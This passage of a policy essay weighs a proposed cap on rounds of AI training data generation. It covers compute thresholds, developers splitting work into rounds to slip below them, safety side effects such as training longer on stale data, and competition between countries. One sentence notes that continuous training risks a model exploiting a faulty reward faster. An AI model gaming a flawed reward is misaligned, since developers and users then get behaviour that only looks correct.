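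A regulator could reduce the burden further by applying the cap only above a threshold of combined generation and training compute. This would exempt university experiments with small models. It would also make enforcement more realistic, because inspectors have little chance of finding small undeclared runs. The threshold would have to apply to the whole chain of rounds, or developers could split the work into rounds that each fell below it, as they could under the draft treaty.

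A cap might also lead developers to train in ways that make models less safe. A developer limited to three datasets has a reason to train longer on each one, and until the next refresh, the old data can reinforce flaws that the verifier missed. The developer could also use outputs from a competitor's model, whose history the inspector can't see. Continuous training also has risks, including faster exploitation of a faulty reward, and no experiment has compared it with fixed-dataset training under a binding cap.

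Competition between countries is a more general difficulty. Amodei considers stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. A cap on rounds is milder than a pause, but the same objection would apply to a country that adopted one alone, on any task where extra rounds provide a real advantage. Where they provide little advantage, a country would give up less by adopting the cap, but the cap would also have less effect.
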